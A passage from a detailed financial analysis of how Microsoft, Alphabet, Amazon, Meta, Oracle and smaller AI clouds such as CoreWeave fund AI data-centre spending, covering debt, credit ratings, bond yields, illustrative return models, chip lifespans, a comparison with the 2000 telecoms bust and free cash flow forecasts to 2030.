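The companies spent the rest on acquisitions, stakes in AI developers and repaying older debt, or kept it as cash, so only part of the $300 billion covered a shortfall.

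FactSet puts the five companies' total debt at about $700 billion in mid-2026. Their ordinary borrowings were roughly $500 billion, so the total seems to include around $200 billion of leases already on their balance sheets. They had about $820 billion more in lease-related commitments not yet on their balance sheets, up from the $662 billion of future leases that Moody's counted at the end of 2025. The debt and these commitments add up to about $1.5 trillion, but that overstates what the companies owe today, because much of the rent is due many years from now and pays for the use of buildings.

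According to FactSet, new debt paid for 9% of capex in fiscal 2024 and 32% in the year to mid-2026. The companies still covered most of their spending themselves.

### How lenders see the five

S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) covers the five companies and SpaceX. The agency expects all six to have negative free operating cash flow, roughly the same measure as free cash flow, in both 2026 and 2027. It does not expect a recovery until 2029. It generally models 2028 as the turning point, with revenue growing faster and capex growing more slowly.

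The forecast already looks wrong for Microsoft in 2026. From January to September, Microsoft's operations brought in $160.1 billion, which was $42 billion more than its capex of $118.1 billion, including finance leases. For free cash flow to end the year below zero, capex would have to exceed operating cash flow by more than $42 billion in the fourth quarter, unless S&P makes very large adjustments to the reported figures.

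S&P has also changed its forecast of when cash flow will recover. In the spring, it expected the recovery to start in 2027 or 2028 and the five companies' capex to reach $1 trillion by 2029. By August, it was forecasting capex of more than $1.3 trillion by 2027. Adding SpaceX to the group explains some of the increase, but probably not most of it.

The agency says it is watching whether AI earns enough revenue, whether demand lasts, whether the companies build too much, and how to treat contracts that behave like debt. The treatment of these contracts already affects ratings. According to PPC Land, S&P added $260 billion of future lease commitments when it calculated Oracle's debt, about twice what Oracle had borrowed.

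The ratings below are S&P's, from the spring for the four companies and from July for Oracle. Cash minus debt is in billions of dollars and excludes leases. The figures for the four come from *Big Tech’s Free Cash Flow is Turning Negative* (Kindig, 2026), and Oracle's is based on its October position.

| | S&P rating | Cash minus debt |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AAA | +38 |
| Alphabet | AA+ | +90 |
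| Amazon | AA | +26 |
| Meta | AA− | +21 |
| Oracle | BBB− | −89 |

On these figures, the five companies had about $86 billion more cash than debt, down from $209 billion five years ago. About $44 billion of Alphabet's cash came from its June share sale.

FactSet puts total debt at the four companies at around one year's EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) or less. Lenders like EBITDA because it approximates the cash available to pay them, but it overstates that cash for a company whose servers wear out in six years, because it leaves out the cost of replacing them.

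Investors have become a little choosier, even about the strong companies. Amazon's $25 billion bond sale in the summer drew orders for 2.5 times the amount offered, down from 3.2 times in March. Advisor Perspectives also notes that insurance against default on the hyperscalers' bonds has become more expensive.

The gap between strong and weak borrowers is much larger. The average yield on junk bonds was 8.41% in mid-October, an 18-month high, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). Oracle paid 7.8% in November, only about 0.6 percentage points below that average and three points above Alphabet's average on its dollar bonds, though the bonds differ in maturity and date.

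### A harder market for smaller AI clouds

CoreWeave is one of several newer companies, known as neoclouds, that rent out AI chips and build mostly with borrowed money. In June it sold bonds due in 2032 that pay 9.625% interest. They yielded about 15% by mid-October and more than 16% by 6 November, according to *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026). At a yield of 15%, a bond bought for $100 in June is worth about $80.

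Borrowing terms had been improving until then. *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026) reports that the data centre developer Applied Digital raised $1.59 billion at 7% for a site that CoreWeave will use, after paying 10% the previous November.

虎嗅网's *CoreWeave，撕开了AI算力债务狂欢的第一道裂缝* (2026) explains why CoreWeave was vulnerable. Its debt rose from $21.6 billion to $35.6 billion in the first half of 2026, and its free cash flow was −$10.5 billion. It planned $35 billion to $39 billion of capex for the year, nearly three times the top of its revenue forecast. Interest was already 24% of its revenue in 2025. The higher yield does not affect the interest on CoreWeave's existing bonds, but each new $10 billion borrowed at 15% would cost about $540 million a year more than at June's rate, or 4% of this year's expected revenue.

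Sirois (2026) writes in *CoreWeave's Demand is There, $41.6B of Corporate Debt Remains* that both CoreWeave and its competitor Nebius have more demand than they can meet, so a lack of customers does not seem to explain the rise in CoreWeave's yield. 虎嗅网 points to renewed expectations of higher US interest rates, while Owen, citing CNBC, mentions new political obstacles to data centres. Interest rates in general are unlikely to explain most of the increase, because CoreWeave's yield rose by more than five percentage points in four months while the average junk yield only reached an 18-month high.

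Other small AI clouds had trouble too. Nebius took a 364-day loan from Citi while junk-bond investors waited for the US midterm elections, according to Second Order's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). Such a short loan is risky for a company buying equipment that takes years to pay for itself, because it must refinance within a year whatever the market is like. Burns (2026), in *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks*, reports that a Korean company's IPO also went badly, but that analysts thought CoreWeave still had other ways to raise money.

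Microsoft rents some of its chips from other cloud companies. If those companies cannot borrow, Microsoft will get capacity later or have to buy more of its own. It might also face less competition for chips and memory.

### Spare borrowing capacity, or dependence on the markets?

One reading is that very strong companies are finally using borrowing capacity they had left idle for years. Their credit ratings and profitability support this. According to CFO Dive, S&P Global found that the AI boom did not yet carry the financial risks that made the dot-com boom vulnerable, though the companies' cash cushion was shrinking.

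The four could borrow roughly $680 billion before credit downgrades become likely. FactSet says downgrades for these companies typically begin when net debt reaches 1.0 to 1.5 times EBITDA, and the estimate uses the lower limit. It also uses operating cash flow, about $677 billion over the latest twelve months, as a stand-in for EBITDA. The four currently have about as much debt as cash, counting leases already on the balance sheet.

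Goldman Sachs calculated in May that if hyperscaler capex grew as fast in 2027 as in 2026, it would approach $1.4 trillion, against $980 billion of operating cash flow. The $420 billion difference would use up the four companies' spare borrowing capacity in about a year and a half. If rating agencies also counted all of the roughly $560 billion in lease commitments not yet on the companies' balance sheets, that capacity would fall to about $120 billion. The estimate without those leases is probably closer to the truth, because agencies discount rent due years from now and EBITDA is growing. A downgrade from AA to A would make borrowing more expensive but wouldn't end it.

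The four companies could survive without raising money from investors, but they would need to raise it to keep increasing capex at this rate. If investors stopped lending, the four could spend their cash reserves for a while and then build less, though their purchase commitments would limit how quickly they could cut spending. Oracle and the neoclouds have much less choice because they need new funding to finish what they have promised customers.

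The market treated borrowers differently in the autumn. Microsoft and Oracle both sold large amounts of bonds within three weeks of CoreWeave's sell-off, though Oracle paid a lot to borrow. Even if the market closed only to the weakest borrowers, it could still affect the four companies, because customers such as OpenAI depend on outside funding.

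## Whether the cash will come back

The companies' free cash flow can recover if their new equipment earns enough to pay for the next round of purchases, or if they buy less. A small model helps tell the two cases apart. Its figures are illustrative and don't come from any company's accounts.

### A dollar of equipment

Suppose a company spends $1 on AI equipment that brings in $0.30 a year, after running costs, for five years. The company gets back $1.50 in total. The investment's internal rate of return, the interest rate at which those five payments are worth $1 today, is about 15%.

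If the company spends $100 every year, it eventually collects $30 a year from each of the previous five years' purchases. That is $150 a year, or 150% of what it spends.

If spending grows by 70% a year, the trend in capex that Epoch AI found, a company that spends $100 this year spent $59, $35, $20, $12 and $7 in the previous five years, most recent first. Those purchases total $133 and bring in about $40 this year. The company therefore has a deficit of about $60, even though every machine still earns 15%.

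The general formula, for equipment that returns *c* a year for *n* years while spending grows at a steady rate *g*, is:

receipts ÷ outlay = c × [1/(1+g) + 1/(1+g)² + … + 1/(1+g)ⁿ]

The right-hand side is the formula for the present value of the payments from $1 of equipment, with the growth rate *g* in place of the interest rate. By definition, that present value is 1 when the interest rate equals the internal rate of return, and a higher *g* makes every term smaller. So in steady growth, the programme runs a deficit whenever spending grows faster than its rate of return. In the example based on Jassy's figures, Amazon's servers had a rate of return of about 25% a year, so they produced spare cash only if purchases grew more slowly than that.

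If spending grows 70% a year, equipment with a five-year life would have to bring in $0.75 a year for every dollar spent on it to avoid a deficit. It would then pay for itself in 16 months, which very few investments do.

A bad investment, meanwhile, can produce a surplus. Equipment that brings in $0.22 a year for each dollar spent earns about 3%, less than the 4.8% Alphabet paid on its dollar bonds in the first half of 2026. Yet if spending stays level, the cash coming in each year is still 110% of that year's outlay. Negative free cash flow alone therefore doesn't show whether an investment is good or bad.

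A recovery in free cash flow isn't proof of success either. Suppose customers lose interest in AI just after the company has spent its $100. The company halves its spending to $50, and rents on all its equipment fall by a quarter. It collects about $51 the next year, so the $60 deficit becomes a small surplus, even though new equipment would now earn only about 4%.

### What the return depends on

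The table shows the internal rate of return for different lives and yearly receipts.

| Life of the equipment | $0.25 a year | $0.30 a year | $0.35 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | −13% | −5% | 2% |
| 4 years | 0% | 8% | 15% |
| 5 years | 8% | 15% | 22% |
| 6 years | 13% | 20% | 26% |

If the original equipment lasts four years instead of five, its return falls from 15% to slightly below 7.8%, the rate Oracle paid on its November bonds. That return would still be comfortable for Alphabet. If the equipment lasts only three years, it loses money.

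If the equipment sits idle for a year before earning anything, its return also falls, from 15% to 11%. Such delays matter because Alphabet had $122.8 billion of property and equipment not yet in use at the end of June. Falling rents lower the return more. If receipts start at $0.30 and drop by 15% each year, the return is about 4%.

The companies' accounts provide a rough check on the $0.30. In the first nine months of 2026, the five companies' operating cash flow was $121 billion higher than a year earlier, or about $161 billion at an annual rate. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts their 2025 capex at $416 billion. If all the extra cash came from that spending, each dollar spent brought in about $0.39 a year, which would be an annual return of 27% if it continued for five years.

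But the older businesses were growing anyway. Operating cash flow at the five companies rose by an average of $68 billion a year between 2020 and 2025. If it would have kept rising by that much without the new equipment, the equipment accounts for only $93 billion of the increase, or $0.22 for each dollar spent, and the return is 4%.

Some of the 2025 equipment was not running yet, which makes the return look too low, while deferred tax and customers' prepayments make it look too high. The evidence so far is consistent with the spending being either an excellent investment or a poor one.

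### The case for optimism

Justin Post, an internet analyst at Bank of America, told the Financial Times in May that the companies saw AI as a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and were all trying to catch up with demand. He thought some borrowing was less risky for them because they had started with strong balance sheets. He expected their free cash flow to be negative only briefly.

Demand has since grown faster. Revenue growth sped up at AWS, Azure and Google Cloud in the third quarter of 2026, when the three businesses together took in about $39 billion more than a year earlier. Amazon and Microsoft both say they could sell more computing power if they had it.

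Advisor Perspectives describes negative free cash flow as a stage in the investment cycle. As more data centres open, the companies collect more revenue and can slow their spending, so free cash flow improves. In the model, this is true of any investment with a positive return, provided that spending eventually slows.

The shortage of capacity is good evidence that the companies have not overbuilt so far, but it is weaker evidence about the equipment they are ordering now. AWS starts spending on a data centre about two years before the servers go in, so a project begun in late 2026 depends on demand in 2029 and later. The signed contracts make that demand more likely, although much of the backlog depends on AI developers that still need outside funding.

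The deficits also look likely to last longer than Post suggested in May. His own bank now forecasts a much larger deficit in 2027 than in 2026.

### Why companies might overbuild

Christian Leuz, the accounting professor who doubted the companies' free cash flow figures, compared the AI build-out to investment cycles in telecoms and chemicals. In these industries, high prices encourage every producer to build. The new plants take years to finish and open at around the same time, so supply exceeds demand and prices fall. Because the producers have already paid for the plants, they keep operating them as long as the price covers their running costs. Returns stay poor until demand catches up or old plants close.

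Leuz told the Financial Times that technology companies have to invest when their competitors do, and called this "essentially a prisoner's dilemma". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by choosing one option whatever the other side does, but both end up worse off than if they had both chosen the other. These invented profits for two cloud companies show how it works:

| | B holds back | B builds |
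|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 1, B earns 15 |
| **A builds** | A earns 15, B earns 1 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

If B holds back, A earns 15 by building and 10 by holding back. If B builds, A earns 4 by building and 1 by holding back. So A builds either way, and B does the same for the same reason. Each earns 4, when both could have earned 10 by holding back. They can't easily agree to build less, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit supply.

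Pichai described a similar choice on a 2024 earnings call. He said that for Google the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting, according to the blog post *AI Capex Arms Race*.

Bank of America's economists reached a similar conclusion with a slightly different argument. 财联社's *美银2027年展望* (2026) describes their idea of "rational overinvestment". They expect only a few companies to win in AI, but every competitor has to invest as if it will be one of the winners. If five companies each build enough to serve 40% of the market, the industry will have twice the capacity the market needs, even if each company's decision was reasonable.

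The economists estimate that AI-related investment in the United States has grown by about 26% a year, after inflation, since early 2025. They think the boom may be larger than people expected, or companies may have brought purchases forward, in which case spending will fall sooner and more sharply. They say it is too early to tell which.

Leuz's argument depends on how much A and B earn when both build (the bottom-right corner of the table). If the market is large enough for them to earn 12 each, they have no dilemma, and building is a good decision. So rivalry explains why companies would keep investing even if returns were poor, but it is not evidence that they will be poor.

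Apple's example suggests that some technology companies can do without heavy AI spending. It avoided large AI investments and used other developers' models, and its shares had gained 23% in 2026 by late July (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026, *Big Tech earnings slam into a market in revolt over AI spending*). But Apple sells phones and computers, whereas a cloud company that ran out of computing power would lose customers directly.

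The spending is also getting harder to stop. 财联社 counted nearly $900 billion of new AI-related commitments at Google, Meta and Microsoft in the second quarter of 2026. Rishi Jaluria, an analyst at RBC Capital Markets, saw almost no end to the growth in capex.

### US telecoms around 2000

The United States opened its telecoms markets to more competition in 1996, just as the internet was taking off. Dozens of companies laid fibre-optic cable across the country and under the oceans. According to USTelecom, the industry's trade association, the sector's capital spending fell from almost $120 billion in 2000 to less than $60 billion in 2003.

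Demand never collapsed, but it grew far more slowly than many people believed. A widely repeated claim held that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold each year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko studied the actual traffic and found that it was roughly doubling each year. Over three years, traffic would grow almost 2,000-fold at the claimed rate and eightfold at the actual rate. A company that planned for anything close to the claimed rate would have had far too much capacity, even though its market was growing.

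New equipment also let each strand of fibre carry much more data, so traffic could grow without new cables. Most of the new fibre went unused for years, and prices for capacity fell steeply.

Global Crossing, which had built an international network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002 with $107 billion of assets, the largest bankruptcy in American history at the time. Accounting fraud was part of the cause.

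The AI boom resembles this in several ways:

- Many companies are building for the same expected demand, with long delays between ordering and opening.
- They are spending an unusually large share of their cash. Cingari reports that in February Goldman Sachs put the hyperscalers' planned capex for 2026 at about 92% of operating cash flow, more than in the dot-com boom. The actual figure for the five passed 100% in the first nine months.
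- Suppliers help to fund their customers. Telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent lent money to the companies that bought from them. 观点网's *美银预测超大规模云厂商2027年自由现金流约负1310亿美元* (2026) gives Bank of America's estimate that hyperscalers have invested about $300 billion in AI companies, which have promised to buy about $1.4 trillion of computing power from the same investors.

AI developers may also learn to do the same work with far fewer chips, which would let each chip serve more customers, as happened with each strand of fibre. But cheaper AI would probably attract more use, and so far use has grown enough to keep chips busy.

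The AI boom differs most clearly from the telecoms boom in how much of the new capacity is being used. Much of the fibre was idle soon after companies laid it, whereas Oracle's customers were using nearly all of its AI chips in September. The builders' finances also differ, because Global Crossing had little income apart from its new network, while the four Big Tech companies have advertising, shopping and software businesses that would survive a slump in AI. Oracle and the smaller AI clouds are financially closer to the telecoms companies.

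Chips also age much faster than cables. One advantage is that spare capacity would disappear within a few years as old chips dropped out of use, but their short life is mostly a disadvantage for whoever paid for them. A three-year slump takes up 15% of the life of a cable that lasts 20 years, but 60% of the life of a chip that lasts five. A company with idle chips therefore can't wait for demand to grow for nearly as long as the buyers of bankrupt telecoms networks could.

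### How long AI chips stay useful

When calculating depreciation for 2025, the five companies assumed similar lives for their servers:

| | Life of servers | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 6 years | Up from 4 in 2023 |
| Microsoft | Up to 6 years | Up from 4 in fiscal 2023 |
| Oracle | 6 years | Up from 5 in fiscal 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 years | Up from 5 in 2025 |
| Amazon | 5 years for some, 6 for others | Down from 6 for some in 2025 |

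Amazon shortened its estimate in the same month that Meta lengthened its own. Amazon attributed the change to the faster pace of AI development.

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that the equipment's real life was only two to three years. He estimated that large technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

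*AI Capex Arms Race* puts yearly depreciation on $690 billion of capex at $115 billion to $140 billion, which corresponds to useful lives of five to six years. With a three-year life, it would be $230 billion. These figures overstate the effect because they treat all capex as short-lived equipment, but the proportions are the same for servers.

If equipment wears out or becomes outdated sooner than expected, free cash flow falls, because the equipment stops earning money and the company has to replace it earlier. Changing only the accounting estimate of how long it will last does not affect free cash flow, because the company has already paid for it.

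Owners usually retire chips that still work. An old chip is worth running as long as its rent covers its electricity and other running costs. But if a data centre has no spare power, the owner may make more money by replacing a working chip with a new one that does several times as much computing with the same power. Nvidia releases faster chips about every year, which is the main reason to expect short lives. Older chips can still do less demanding work, such as running smaller models.

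Rental prices are the best evidence of how quickly chips lose value, and in 2025 they supported the pessimists. In June 2025 Amazon cut its list price for servers with Nvidia's H100 chip by 44%, about two years after introducing them, a fall of 25% a year. If the receipts in the model fell that quickly, the equipment would return only $0.92 for each dollar spent. This overstates the loss on equipment rented to most large customers, because they sign fixed-price contracts.

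Rental prices then rose. In January 2026 Amazon raised its prices for reserving some AI servers by about 15%. By September Oracle was getting higher rents than before for chips that were mostly at least four years old, which is hard to reconcile with chips having a useful life of only two or three years.

However, these prices come from a shortage. Customers who can't get new chips will pay well for old ones, and rising memory prices have made new servers more expensive, which also raises the value of existing ones. If supply catches up with demand, both effects will weaken. The 2026 evidence shows that four-year-old chips can be valuable during a shortage, but nobody has yet seen what this many chips are worth when capacity is plentiful.

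Oracle's old chips also date from before the boom, when companies bought far fewer. The equipment bought in 2026 will reach the same age in 2030, along with hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of similar machines.

### Forecasts for 2027 and beyond

In May, analysts expected free cash flow to improve in 2027. By July, the estimates for the five companies no longer showed that improvement. Murugaboopathy and Dogra found that analysts expected operating cash flow to be $340 billion higher in 2027 than in 2025, and capex $534 billion higher. These estimates implied that free cash flow would fall by $194 billion, from about $190–200 billion in 2025 to roughly zero in 2027.

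The forecasts became worse after the second-quarter results. In early August, 中财网's *AI支出暴增拖累科技巨头自由现金流 2026年或转负* (2026) gave forecasts of the four companies' free cash flow: −$64 billion in 2026, −$144 billion in 2027 and −$186 billion in 2028. It credits them only to "bank analysts", without naming the bank. The same analysts thought free cash flow could rise well above its 2020–2024 highs once all the new capacity was running.

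Slashdot's *Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle Expect a Negative Cash Flow* reported a different forecast, in which the five companies' free cash flow is about zero in 2026 and −$125 billion in 2027.

The latest forecasts come from Bank of America. Il Sole 24 Ore's *AI, conto salato per le big tech* (2026) reported on 21 October that the bank expected the five to burn 163 billion, presumably in dollars, in 2027. On 29 November, 观点网 put the bank's figures for hyperscalers at about $204 billion in 2025, close to zero in 2026 and −$131 billion in 2027.

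| Forecast made in 2026 | Companies | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May, analysts' consensus | The four | Positive, but lowest since 2014 | Improvement | – |
| July, analysts' consensus | The five | – | About zero (calculated) | – |
| August, unnamed bank analysts | The four | −$64 billion | −$144 billion | −$186 billion |
| August, Slashdot | The five | About zero | −$125 billion | – |
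| October, Bank of America | The five | – | −163 billion | – |
| November, Bank of America | Hyperscalers | About zero | −$131 billion | – |

The bank's forecast for 2027 improved slightly during the autumn, but the change could come from a difference in the companies covered or the definitions used.

The four companies' combined free cash flow for 2026 looks likely to be closer to zero than to −$64 billion. It was about $2 billion in the first nine months. On the assumptions used earlier for each company, the fourth-quarter figure would be between −$9 billion and $18 billion. Even if Amazon exceeded its budget by spending as much as it did in the third quarter, the combined total for the year would be no lower than about −$35 billion.

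The August analysts also put 2026 capex at about $860 billion, above the four companies' budgets of $720 billion to $740 billion. The analysts may have counted leases that the companies leave out. If so, their free cash flow figures aren't directly comparable with the reported ones.

Forecasts for 2027 are much less certain. Analysts' estimates of the five companies' 2026 capex rose from about $485 billion in January to around $730 billion in July. If the 2027 estimates are off by the same proportion, the error would be several hundred billion dollars, far more than any of the deficits in the table.

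When free cash flow recovers depends mainly on when capex stops growing. Analysts expect capex to rise from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030, according to Vanguard. The next table applies the model to this spending, in billions of dollars, treating all capex since 2021 as equipment with a five-year life.

| | Capex | Receipts at $0.30 | Balance | Receipts at $0.25 | Balance |
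|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 777 | 330 | −447 | 275 | −502 |
| 2027 | 1,100 | 524 | −576 | 437 | −663 |
| 2028 | 1,200 | 806 | −394 | 672 | −528 |
| 2029 | 1,100 | 1,120 | +20 | 934 | −166 |
| 2030 | 1,200 | 1,378 | +178 | 1,148 | −52 |

At $0.30 a year, the equipment starts to pay for its replacement in 2029, the year S&P Global Ratings expects free cash flow to recover. At $0.25, the equipment doesn't start to pay for its replacement until after 2030.

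The companies' total free cash flow would recover earlier, because their older businesses also bring in cash. Total free cash flow in 2026 is close to zero, so at $0.30 those businesses must be contributing about $450 billion. If they contribute the same in 2027, the total would be about −$126 billion, which is very close to Bank of America's forecast, though partly by luck. The total would turn positive in 2028, but the August analysts expected that year to be the worst. They may assume more capex, a lower return or a longer wait before new data centres earn anything.

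All of this assumes that capex levels off. The companies have given little sign that it will, and Amazon has already promised a significant increase in 2027. Bank of America's economists expect overall business investment to stay strong at least until mid-2027 and then slow. They did not include an outright fall in their main forecast because they could not judge when it would come.

Some companies will recover later than others. Meta's free cash flow should be near zero in 2026. S&P expects the company to have a cash deficit of $71 billion in 2027 and has given Meta's credit rating a negative outlook, according to a 1 November analysis in the Israeli newspaper Globes. A deficit of that size makes the scenarios in which Meta has to raise $200 billion over several years look much less extreme.

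### Earnings per share or cash flow

Mark Schilsky of JPMorgan thinks investors care far more about earnings per share than free cash flow. If so, they may not mind waiting for the cash to come back. But Fridson (2026), in *AI could end Wall Street’s EPS obsession*, argues that investors are turning to cash flow as a more tangible result.

Share prices give some support to both. In July Alphabet's shares fell more than 7% in a day after it reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow and raised its capex budget, even though Google Cloud grew much faster than expected. Jason Lemire of Bold Wealth Partners told Wittenstein and Vlastelica that investors used to welcome more capex, but "now it is the less the better". A week later Amazon also reported negative free cash flow and raised its budget, but its shares rose.

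Investors are paying much less than they used to for each dollar of Microsoft's and Meta's earnings, which suggests that they no longer take earnings at face value. In late July Microsoft's shares cost 19 times its expected yearly profit, compared with an average of 27 over the previous decade. Meta's cost about 14 times, down from 20. But the lower valuations may also reflect a fear that AI will damage the companies' older businesses, which is a separate concern from the fall in free cash flow.

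Free cash flow has one clear advantage over profit, which is that it subtracts running costs and capital expenditure in full, so recording one as the other does not change it. In June 2002, during the telecoms bust, WorldCom admitted that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as capital expenditure. This raised its profit, because it could spread the costs over many years, but left its free cash flow the same.

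Reported profit can mislead without any fraud if equipment wears out early. The company that spends $100 after years of 70% growth would lose money on every purchase if its chips lasted three years instead of five, because each dollar of equipment would bring in only $0.90. If it still assumed a five-year life and wrote off the remaining value when the chips stopped earning, it would report a profit of $3 this year, from receipts of $34 less depreciation of $23 and write-offs of $8. Its large recent purchases would be earning more than their depreciation, and the losses on them would still be two or three years away. As long as its spending kept growing at this rate, the company could go on reporting a profit from equipment that never pays for itself.
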